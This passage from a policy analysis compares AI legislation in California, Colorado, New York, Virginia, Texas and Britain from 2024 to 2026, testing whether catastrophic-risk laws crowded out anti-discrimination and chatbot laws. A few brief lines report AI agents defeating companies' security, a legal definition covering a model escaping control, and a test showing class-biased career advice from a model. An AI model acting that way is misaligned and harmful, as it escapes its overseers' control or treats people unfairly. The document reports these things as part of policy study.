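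In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the election laws, one because it conflicted with the federal law that shields online platforms and the other on free-speech grounds. Neither ruling was related to catastrophic-risk policy.

### The discrimination bill that failed in 2024

The main present-harm bill to fail that year was AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It covered the "critical decisions" that Newsom would soon criticize SB 1047 for leaving out. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 2930*, the bill would have required impact assessments of automated decision tools, including their potential for bias. People would have been told when a tool was being used to make a decision about them, and could have opted out, received an explanation and corrected wrong data.

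The IAPP's *A view from DC* named AB 2930 and SB 1047 as the most famous of the year's AI bills, and both reached the final week of the session. AB 2930, Bauer-Kahan's bill, originally covered housing, finance and legal services as well as jobs. Lawmakers narrowed it to employment and then shelved it about 15 minutes before they adjourned, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024).

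The timing is suspicious, since legislators had approved SB 1047 only days before. But AB 331, an earlier version of the discrimination bill, had died in an Assembly committee in May 2023, nine months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Staff at the state's privacy agency had also warned in July 2024 that AB 2930 overlapped significantly with California's existing privacy law, under which the agency was writing its own rules on automated decisions (CPPA, 2024).

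### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to propose guardrails. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out of that request in June 2025. Its co-writers included Deborah Raji, who criticized extinction warnings in 2023. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of rogue AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who is skeptical of such warnings.

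The report concentrates on frontier models because its writers understood the governor's request that way. It leaves out AI's effects on work, the environmental effects of data centers, and "the full range" of ways people can misuse AI. In his 2024 announcement, Newsom had treated the workplace separately, promising talks among academics, labor and business rather than a set of recommended guardrails. This is a small sign that frontier models got more of the state's expert attention.

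Within that scope, Bommasani and colleagues mostly recommend tools that suit both kinds of risk. They say policymakers should not wait for harm to occur before acting, and should also draw evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons. They recommend "adverse event reporting", which collects reports of harm after a model's release, and suggest that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems it reveals. They also ask for more transparency about how companies acquire data, their safety tests and the effects of their models in use.

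The report does not endorse any particular bill, but Wiener used it to expand SB 53, which he had introduced in January 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing.

### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

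SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way as the later FRONTIER Act in Congress. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, because an AI model helps with a weapon, commits a crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, with the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines as the draft Great American AI Act. The Governor of California (2025) also lists whistleblower protection, a civil penalty that the attorney general enforces, and yearly advice from the state's technology department on updating the law. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

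A hiring system that rejected ten thousand women would not trigger any of these duties. A series of suicides linked to a chatbot would not trigger them either, and the federal bill has the same gap. The reporting channel is therefore narrower than the one Bommasani and colleagues had described, which included present harms. That resembles crowding out, but SB 53 never contained a broader reporting duty. A broader duty would have covered many more companies, and the bill was already short of political support. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that it lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. An earlier draft had required independent audits.

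### SB 243 and the other harm laws of 2025

On 13 October, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* describes it as the first comprehensive state law on such chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. For users they know to be minors, they must also give regular reminders that the chatbot is AI and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. From July 2027, they must report their crisis referrals to the state each year.

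SB 243, the 2025 law on present harms, lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while SB 53, the frontier AI law, leaves enforcement to the attorney general. SB 243 therefore gives victims the stronger remedy, though SB 53 has the higher maximum penalty.

Newsom signed several other present-harm bills that autumn. AB 489 bars chatbots from posing as licensed health professionals, and AB 621 strengthens the law against sexual deepfakes. AB 325 targets companies that use shared pricing software to fix prices. AB 316 stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. AB 853 requires large online platforms to show users whether content carries marks of AI origin. It also delayed the start of the 2024 content-marking law until August 2026.

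### The harm bills that failed in 2025

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people and required them to tell workers about the systems they used. Unions sponsored it, and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the opposition. Newsom vetoed it in October, arguing that its notice rules would burden companies that used harmless tools and that the state should first see how the privacy agency's new regulations worked.

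That is hard to reconcile with his 2024 veto, in which he faulted a bill for ignoring critical decisions, because the bill he rejected in 2025 regulated them. His stated reasons for the two vetoes share only a preference for narrower rules.

Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conduct. Industry groups had opposed the bill, and Newsom said it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. On the same day he signed SB 243, a milder companion-chatbot bill, so AB 1064's closest competitor was another bill about present harms.

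AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's successor to AB 2930, never reached the governor. It covered decisions about jobs, housing, school admissions and other important matters, and required tests for bias. The Service Employees International Union's California branch and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored it. The bill passed the Assembly 50 to 16, the Senate's judiciary committee 11 to 2 and its appropriations committee 5 to 2, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018*. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for it in the judiciary committee.

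Bauer-Kahan postponed AB 1018 in the last hours of the 2025 session. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), she said the pause would allow talks with interested groups and the governor's office, and called it "not a retreat". CalMatters (2025) counted more than 70 opponents. Hospitals were among them, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that technology companies' concerns helped stop the bill.

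Other bills failed or stalled over money. In August 2025 the appropriations committees stopped bills on AI-set prices and on data centers' energy use, according to LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices*. They also delayed two bills closer to the safety agenda, one to register AI auditors and one to require human oversight of AI at places such as dams. If the committees had been making room for safety bills, they probably would not have delayed those two.

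### The 2026 session

In 2026 Newsom signed McNerney's SB 947, a rewritten version of the bill he had rejected. Starting in July 2027, it bans employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or fire someone. No other state has such a ban, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). An employer that relies mainly on an automated system must have a human corroborate its output and must notify the worker. CalChamber opposed this bill too, complaining of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" (quoted in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

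Presidential politics probably explains the change better than anything in the bill. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. The laws he signed also require employers to disclose when AI substantially causes a mass layoff, and forbid most workplace tools that infer employees' emotions. Another new law requires developers of software that guides medical decisions to take reasonable steps to reduce bias.

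SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law", strengthened the previous year's chatbot law. Operators must assess the risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits, and an injured child or a parent can sue. Tobey and colleagues call it the only American law to require either the assessment or the audit.

The audit provisions for catastrophic risk are weaker. SB 813, also by McNerney, sets up a state framework for independent organizations that assess the risks of AI systems and models. McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary and says SB 813 puts one of the frontier report's main recommendations into law. A companion law, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both laws could serve catastrophic-risk or present-harm policy, since an auditor might test a model for bioweapons knowledge or a hiring tool for racial bias.

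Alarm about catastrophe peaked in Sacramento that September. On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order in response to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and to cases of AI agents defeating companies' security. The order revived parts of SB 1047, including the "kill switch", according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). On 30 September, Newsom signed the worker bills and a law that makes gene synthesis companies verify customers and check what they ship. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps toward mandatory safety standards.

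AB 1018 failed again. Senators took it off the inactive file on 21 August and amended it on 28 August. California requires 72 hours between the last change to a bill and the final vote, so the Senate could not vote before 31 August, the last day of the session, and the Assembly would have had to accept the changes the same day. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* shows no vote after the bill became ready for one on 30 August, and the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) does not list it among the bills that passed.

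### The bills by year

The table covers bills that officials or lawyers tracking the session treated as AI bills and that would place duties on companies, professionals or other private parties. It excludes bills on driverless vehicles and rules for the government's own operations. A bill counts as stalled if it won at least one committee vote but did not reach a final vote that year. "Both" means the bill's duties could apply to either kind of risk. The counts of harm laws signed in 2025 and 2026 are minimums, and the last two columns name only the main cases.

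| Year | Kind of bill | Signed | Vetoed | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Catastrophic risk | None | SB 1047 | None |
| 2024 | Present harms | 14 | No major bill | AB 2930 |
| 2025 | Catastrophic risk | SB 53 | None | None |
| 2025 | Present harms | At least 6, including SB 243 | SB 7, AB 1064 | AB 1018 |
| 2025 | Both | None | None | AB 1405 |
| 2026 | Catastrophic risk | AB 1864 (gene synthesis) | None | None |
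| 2026 | Present harms | At least 10, including SB 947 and SB 1119 | Two bills on health care workers | AB 1018 |
| 2026 | Both | SB 813, AB 1405 | None | None |

The counts for the last two years are minimums, so the drop from 14 signed harm laws to six does not establish a real decline. The laws also differ greatly in importance. Several of the 2024 laws extended existing crimes to AI-made images, while SB 947 changes how employers can fire people.

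### Whether a harm bill lost votes, time or text

If a frontier bill had taken votes from AB 1018, some of the frontier bill's supporters should have abandoned AB 1018. Wiener did not, and AB 1018 won every recorded vote by at least two to one. But it never had a vote on the Senate floor, where it needed 21 of 40 members, so a private count by its author might have shown losses that don't appear in the recorded votes.

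It is more plausible that catastrophic-risk bills took time from present-harm bills. Bauer-Kahan's bills ran out of time at the end of three sessions, and in 2025 the Senate gave SB 53 its final approval within hours of the postponement of AB 1018. For most of each summer, though, Senate bills such as SB 53 were in Assembly committees, while Assembly bills such as AB 1018 were in Senate committees. The two bills were before the same chamber only for the last vote on SB 53, which took a few minutes. In 2026 legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day, so floor time was scarce, but child safety, privacy and workplace bills used far more of it than the two audit bills did.

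It is harder to rule out that AB 1018 competed with an audit bill for Bauer-Kahan's time. In 2026 she was responsible for both AB 1018 and AB 1405, and *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) describes how the legislators behind the two audit bills joined forces. The audit bills passed and AB 1018 did not, but McNerney got both an audit law and a workplace law through in the same year.

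Lawmakers did cut text from present-harm bills, most clearly when they narrowed AB 2930 to cover only employment. But they didn't replace that text with catastrophic-risk provisions, and the same kind of industry pressure led them to cut text from SB 53, a catastrophic-risk bill. Business opposition therefore explains more of the failures than competition between the two causes does.

The general discrimination bill offers the best repeated test of crowding out. It failed every year from 2023 to 2026, regardless of what happened to frontier policy. There was no frontier bill in 2023, Newsom vetoed one in 2024 and signed one in 2025, and the main new laws in 2026 were on audits.

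Signing SB 53 may still have made Newsom less willing to sign present-harm bills. A governor who wants to stay on good terms with the technology industry may sign only so many laws it dislikes in a year, and Newsom vetoed SB 7 and AB 1064 two weeks after he signed SB 53. His decisions in 2026 are evidence against a fixed limit, although by then he was also trying to win union support. The veto messages would not mention a bargain with the industry, but memos from his office or lobbyists' accounts of what they got in return for accepting SB 53 could show whether one existed.

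## Colorado, New York and other states

In 2024 Colorado passed the kind of algorithmic discrimination law that California's legislature kept failing to pass. Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and no other state had a broader law of this kind. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before it had taken effect. New York's governor had signed a law on frontier models five months earlier, but the votes and testimony in Colorado make it hard to believe that worry about catastrophe had displaced worry about discrimination.

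### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race or disability. The word "impact" extends the act to unintended harm, such as a hiring filter rejecting disabled applicants at a higher rate than others.

The act required developers, who make high-risk systems, and deployers, who use them to make decisions, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), courts would presume that developers had taken reasonable care if they documented their systems for deployers, published a statement on how they managed the risk, and told the attorney general within 90 days of learning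 that a system had probably discriminated. Courts would presume the same of deployers that had a risk management program, completed an impact assessment and did a yearly review. Deployers also had to tell people when software was a substantial factor in a decision, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

The act did not address weapons or loss of control. The bill as introduced had provisions on general-purpose models, but according to DataGuidance's *Colorado* (2024), these concerned copyright policies and summaries of training content. Legislators dropped them before passage.

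### The first objections

The Senate first passed the bill 23 to 11, and the House passed it 41 to 22. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024 but sent lawmakers a letter of reservations. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he worried about the effect on the state's technology industry and a patchwork of state rules. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the requirements vague and complained that people could appeal any decision they disliked. A joint business letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), warned of harm to companies "large and small" and to AI startups.

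Some critics wanted a stricter act. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the enforcement provisions in Colorado's act were very weak and the small-business exemption too broad. He still considered the act as good as he could hope for, because he traced it to model legislation from Workday, a company that sells hiring software. Workday said it had talked to lawmakers in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado.

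In June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's main sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise the act. They wanted a narrower definition of AI, fewer duties for small companies that use other firms' software, and investigations after the fact instead of advance disclosure. This set the direction of the 2026 law seven months before Trump returned to office.

### The delays and a frontier bill

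The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, made up of 26 legislators, business representatives, academics and advocates, spent the following months considering changes. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists members' firm disagreements, including those over the duty of care, the small-business exemption, trade secrets and the right to appeal. None of the listed disagreements concerned catastrophic risk.

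In 2025 the Colorado legislature considered a frontier-AI bill, HB25-1212, which would have protected workers who reported public-safety dangers at AI developers. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *HB25-1212* (2025), it applied only to companies that had trained a model at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Representative Manny Rutinel and Senator Lisa Cutter as sponsors. Both had also sponsored the discrimination act, which suggests that work on frontier models was not taking supporters away from it. According to FastDemocracy's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado lobbied for the frontier bill and a business group, the Colorado Competitive Council, lobbied against it.

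The frontier bill won a committee vote of 7 to 3 in March, but the full House never voted on it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the last postponement on 5 May. According to the National Law Review (2025), a Senate committee shelved Rodriguez's bill to amend the discrimination act that same day, after Rodriguez himself had reportedly decided to drop it. Both bills failed, so neither gained from the other's defeat.

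In August, Polis put AI on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to close a budget gap. Rodriguez proposed lighter disclosure rules but also wanted to make developers and deployers jointly liable, so that an injured person could recover the full damages from either. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that technology companies objected that no other state had such a rule, and that Rodriguez, facing defeat, turned his proposal into a bill that only delayed the original act from February to June 2026. School boards and school executives, who said they could not afford to comply by February, welcomed the delay. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored both the original act and the new bill, took her name off the bill in protest, complaining that the companies "didn't want to be responsible for the products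 that they make".

### The 2026 replacement

Polis then appointed a working group that met in private from October 2025. Business and technology groups often disagreed with civil rights and labor groups. In March 2026 the working group unanimously agreed on a replacement, as reported in The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). The hardest questions had been liability, appeals and definitions.

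Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April, arguing among other things that the 2024 act violated its freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, objecting that the act made companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. On 27 April a judge halted enforcement of the act, with the state's agreement.

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The ACLU, a disability coalition, the hospital association and the technology association all testified for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). Consumer Reports, Data & Society and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments, and no witness opposed it outright. The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

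The table compares the laws. It draws on the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) and Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk management program and impact assessment | Deployers | Removed |
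| Technical documentation for deployers | Developers | Kept |
| Notice that software is in use | Deployers | Kept |
| Correction of data and human review | Deployers | Kept |
| Guaranteed time to fix a violation before the state sues | None | 60 days, until 2030 |
| Start | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

A rejected job applicant in Colorado will be able to learn what part the software played and ask a person to review the decision. But the employer no longer has to check in advance whether the software rejects disabled applicants more often than others. Applicants lose that protection, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

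Civil rights groups may not have liked the result, despite the near-unanimous votes. By May the alternative was a stronger act that the state had agreed not to enforce. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, described the bill as repealing significant portions of the act.

Even the weaker law may have little effect at first. The court order reproduced in *xAI v. Weiser* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, 2026) also covers any replacement passed in the 2026 session. It bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. Those rules were still drafts in October. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology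 Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least another twelve months, while EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

Colorado did not replace what it repealed with any catastrophic-risk provision. *Summary of Legislation 2026*, a survey by the legislature's staff (Vivek, 2026), lists no frontier law among the year's AI bills, but it does list new laws on children's use of chatbots, AI in psychotherapy and health insurers' use of AI to review treatment. Governor Polis vetoed a bill against using surveillance data to set prices and wages. The repeal was unrelated to catastrophic-risk policy, and the record leaves little doubt that business opposition and a sympathetic governor were behind it.

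### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed a frontier law, so it offers a better test of whether catastrophic-risk and present-harm policy compete. The legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto it or replace all its text with California's frontier law. She signed the original bill on 19 December in return for legislators' promise to amend it later, a common arrangement in New York. City & State New York (2025) reported that legislative leaders had strengthened her first proposal, though they accepted most of California's language.

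The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act amendments 58 to 1 in January, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect in January 2027. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. But MultiState notes that the final version does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, by Andrews, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which also weakened Colorado's discrimination act.

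New York passed several laws on present harms in the same period. Its May 2025 budget required companies to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price, and required providers of companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Hochul signed two more laws on 11 December, eight days before she signed the RAISE Act. According to The Fashion Law, one requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, and the other requires companies to get consent from a dead performer's heirs before making a digital copy of the performer.

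These measures are modest. The fine for a hidden synthetic performer starts at $1,000, and none of the four laws deals with discrimination, so a critic could reasonably say that New York had saved its most ambitious AI law for catastrophic risk. But in 2026 the state Senate also passed the New York AI Act, a discrimination bill modeled on Colorado's that would require independent audits, and sent it to the Assembly in June. Senators had approved the RAISE amendments less than five months earlier, so work on the frontier law did not stop them from acting on discrimination. New York fits the definition of an addition, although its general discrimination bill had not become law.

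### Virginia and Texas

Virginia came close to joining Colorado in early 2025, when its legislature passed HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI systems. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, arguing that it would hold back economic growth and most burden small firms and startups without large compliance departments. Opponents of such bills also compared them to the EU's AI Act. Civil society groups replied that Virginia's bill was much narrower, according to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the think tank FPF. In 2026 Virginia passed a law that only orders a study of independent organizations that could assess AI systems.

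In Texas, the first version of Representative Giovanni Capriglione's bill, filed in December 2024, resembled Colorado's act. Business could accept the version that passed in June 2025, HB 149. It bans AI developed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate effect does not by itself prove intent. A hiring filter that unintentionally rejects more disabled applicants would therefore be legal under HB 149, though it could still break other laws. The act also forbids developing AI to encourage self-harm or to make child sexual abuse material.

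Gluck and colleagues describe further concessions to companies in Texas's HB 149. It set up a "sandbox", in which firms test products under relaxed rules, and gave a defense to companies that fix a violation and follow a recognized risk framework. Neither Virginia nor Texas replaced what it rejected with frontier rules. Virginia's Governor Youngkin objected to the cost, and Texas kept bans on several present harms while dropping general duties to look for bias.

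### The count of bills, 2024 to 2026

Broad trackers counted between 600 and 700 state AI bills in 2024 and more than 1,000 in 2025. For 2026, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an analysis by the startup lobbying group Engine, counts more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Engine doesn't say what it counts as an AI bill, and broad totals usually include bills that barely mention AI.

Gluck and colleagues used a stricter rule and counted 210 bills from 2025, in 42 states, that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. They left out changes to criminal law and bills focused on elections or housing, so their figures miss many laws on sexual deepfakes and probably understate the number of present-harm bills.

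Their chart of subjects gives percentages, and some bills carry more than one label. The percentages fit a total of about 239 labels, which implies that about 28 bills dealt with high-risk or automated decisions, 9 with chatbots and 7 with frontier models. Another 13 or so carried the label "AI safety". Even if all of those concerned catastrophe, they and the frontier-model bills together would be fewer than the bills on automated decisions.

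| Year | Broad laws on automated decisions | Frontier laws | Chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Colorado's enacted; Connecticut's bill failed | California's bill vetoed | None |
| 2025 | About 28 bills, no new general law; Virginia's vetoed | About 7 bills; California and New York enacted laws | About 9 bills; probably 4 enacted |
| 2026 | Colorado's replaced; New York's passed one chamber | Illinois and Connecticut enacted laws | Nearly 100 bills; at least 12 enacted |

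Gluck and colleagues count five chatbot laws for 2025, but they treat California's AB 1064 as enacted, though Newsom vetoed it. The 2026 chatbot total comes from *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026), which counts bills specifically about chatbots and gives details of those that have passed at least one chamber. Its counting rule is not identical to the one used for 2025, but the rise from about nine to nearly a hundred is too large for that difference to explain.

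In 2025, lawmakers introduced about four times as many bills on automated decisions as on frontier models, and only government use of AI had a larger share of the labels. But they struggled to pass these bills. Only five advanced beyond one chamber, and 19 never got past introduction. Several states instead extended existing laws. Connecticut, for example, amended its privacy act to cover more automated decisions. No tracker has a comparable count of these bills for 2026, so it is unclear whether introductions fell that year too.

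### Why the broad bills lost

Industry opposition is the best-supported explanation for the setbacks to broad discrimination bills. Companies and their associations fought Colorado's act from before its signing until its repeal. Connecticut's 2024 bill reportedly died after the state's Democratic governor threatened a veto. But business groups also weakened the RAISE Act, a frontier bill, so opposition alone cannot explain why frontier bills sometimes passed when broad discrimination bills did not.

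The number of businesses affected helps explain the difference. Colorado's act applied to employers, lenders, insurers, hospitals and schools throughout the state, and many of them complained to their legislators. The RAISE Act covers a handful of companies, few of which have their headquarters in New York. A legislator can support a frontier bill like this without drawing complaints from local institutions such as hospitals. Colorado exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some duties, but Polis and Youngkin still objected on behalf of smaller firms.

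Federal pressure came too late to start the retreat. The threat in Connecticut dates from 2024, Youngkin's veto came nine months before Trump's order against state AI laws, and Colorado's working group reached its deal before the Justice Department went to court. But the pressure probably helped complete the retreat. Ropes & Gray name federal scrutiny as one cause of the 2026 rewrite of Colorado's act, and the lawsuit left the old act unenforceable. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) describes a bill in another state that won a committee vote 18 to 0 but reportedly had no chance in the House, after the Trump administration raised concerns. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

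Legislators also turned to narrower harm bills. The IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that bills on chatbots, health systems and algorithmic pricing were replacing general ones, although scrutiny of frontier models also grew. Oregon's 2026 chatbot law is narrower than Colorado's act but stronger in one respect, because it lets injured people sue, which Colorado's act never did. But a chatbot law that protects a teenager in distress does nothing for a rejected tenant. If any subject took legislators' time from discrimination bills, the numbers suggest it was more likely chatbots than bioweapons, which would mean that one present harm crowded out another.

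Connecticut is the only state where frontier rules may have replaced discrimination rules. Its Senate passed a broad discrimination bill in 2024 and a much reduced version, mostly about transparency, in 2025, but neither became law. In 2026 legislators passed SB 5, which regulates frontier developers, protects young people online, sets rules for chatbots and creates a sandbox. Senators had already cut most of the discrimination duties from the 2025 bill to win votes, which suggests that frontier rules were not the main reason those duties disappeared. Frontier rules may still have made it easier for legislators to claim success on AI and leave discrimination for another year, but the bill texts are not enough to determine whether that happened.

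## National strategies in Britain, South Korea and China

Critics who say catastrophic-risk warnings crowd out present-harm policy can point to more evidence in Britain than almost anywhere else. The British government held the first international summit on frontier AI in November 2023, and fifteen months later it announced that its AI institute would not focus on bias. South Korea and China sent officials to the summit but regulated AI differently from Britain. South Korea's parliament passed a single statute with duties covering both catastrophic risks and present harms. China's regulators wrote binding rules on present harms and have dealt with catastrophic risk mostly through guidance.

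### British strategy, 2021 to 2025

The British government addressed catastrophic risk from AI before the alarm of 2023. In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, it said it took seriously the long-term risk of an artificial general intelligence whose goals differ from people's, and promised to assess that risk. It also promised a standard for disclosing the algorithms that public bodies use, and a white paper on regulation.

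Britain's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, appeared on 29 March 2023, a week after the letter calling for a pause. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. Ministers wanted no new regulator and no immediate law, though they expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles. They also planned a central team to watch for risks, including unlikely but severe ones such as AI-assisted biological attacks.

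Matt Clifford, an investor who had been the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025. Most of its 50 recommendations concern data centers, the use of AI in public services, and British AI companies. Clifford wanted regulators to get more money for AI skills, but also to report each year on how they had helped AI-driven growth. None of his recommendations directly addresses discrimination by AI systems or calls for binding rules on frontier models.

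| Document | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy, 2021 | Disclosure of public algorithms, plans for regulation | Promise to assess long-term risk |
| White paper, March 2023 | Five principles, including fairness | Central monitoring of severe risks |
| Bletchley papers, November 2023 | One of four roundtables on risk | Three of four roundtables on risk |
| Action plan, January 2025 | Money for regulators' skills | Support for the AI institute |

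These documents stated priorities but created no duties that a court could enforce. They gave less prominence to both fairness and catastrophic risk in 2025 than in 2023, and the 2025 plan was mainly about economic growth.

### The Bletchley summit

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would focus on two dangers from frontier models: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. It said this focus was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", such as misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. The government thought those risks were better dealt with in other international forums and through each country's own policies, which in Britain meant the white paper.

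The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes the chairs' notes from four roundtables on risk. Three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. Participants in the loss-of-control roundtable agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but they could not rule it out for future ones, and they discussed restricting or even pausing some development. The fourth roundtable covered AI's effects on society, including crime, elections and inequality. Its participants used the language of catastrophic risk, calling these risks an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and fairness. They asked governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy and liability apply to AI, and to test models for their effects on society.

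Two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations and experts criticized it in a letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) quotes at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories, including Amnesty International and the main British and American trade union federations, called the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused" on remote existential risks. Their examples of present harms were people fired by an algorithm, people unfairly profiled for a loan, and predictive policing.

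The letter's signatories objected to both the event's subject and its guest list. The organizers had limited the event to around 100 participants, and the signatories described civil society's role as "selective and limited", although one of them, the AI Now Institute, had been invited. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for work on future risks.

Catastrophic risk took most of the summit's time for discussing risk. The organizers had promised that present harms would get attention elsewhere, and whether the summit's focus left anyone less protected depends on that promise, which the government only partly kept. The Online Safety Act, which became law six days before the summit opened, makes platforms deal with illegal content and strengthened the law against sharing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. But in February 2024 ministers left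 the white paper's principles voluntary and postponed the legal duty on regulators.

The British government also announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. A year earlier, it had promised an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI institute. The tenfold difference fits critics' claim that catastrophic-risk policy crowds out present-harm policy. However, much of the larger sum was available because of interest in frontier models, and the Treasury might not have given it to the equality regulator instead.

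### The AI Safety Institute's early work on bias

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit. In its launch announcement, the UK government promised to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for testing: misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy harms, biased outputs and "systemic discrimination".

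The AI Safety Institute (2024) tested a language model for bias, a present harm, by having it act as a teenager's friend and recommend a career. Its researchers invented teenagers with different interests and personalities, then varied their sex or their parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose career advice because careers affect earnings, and many earlier tests of bias hadn't measured anything so concrete.

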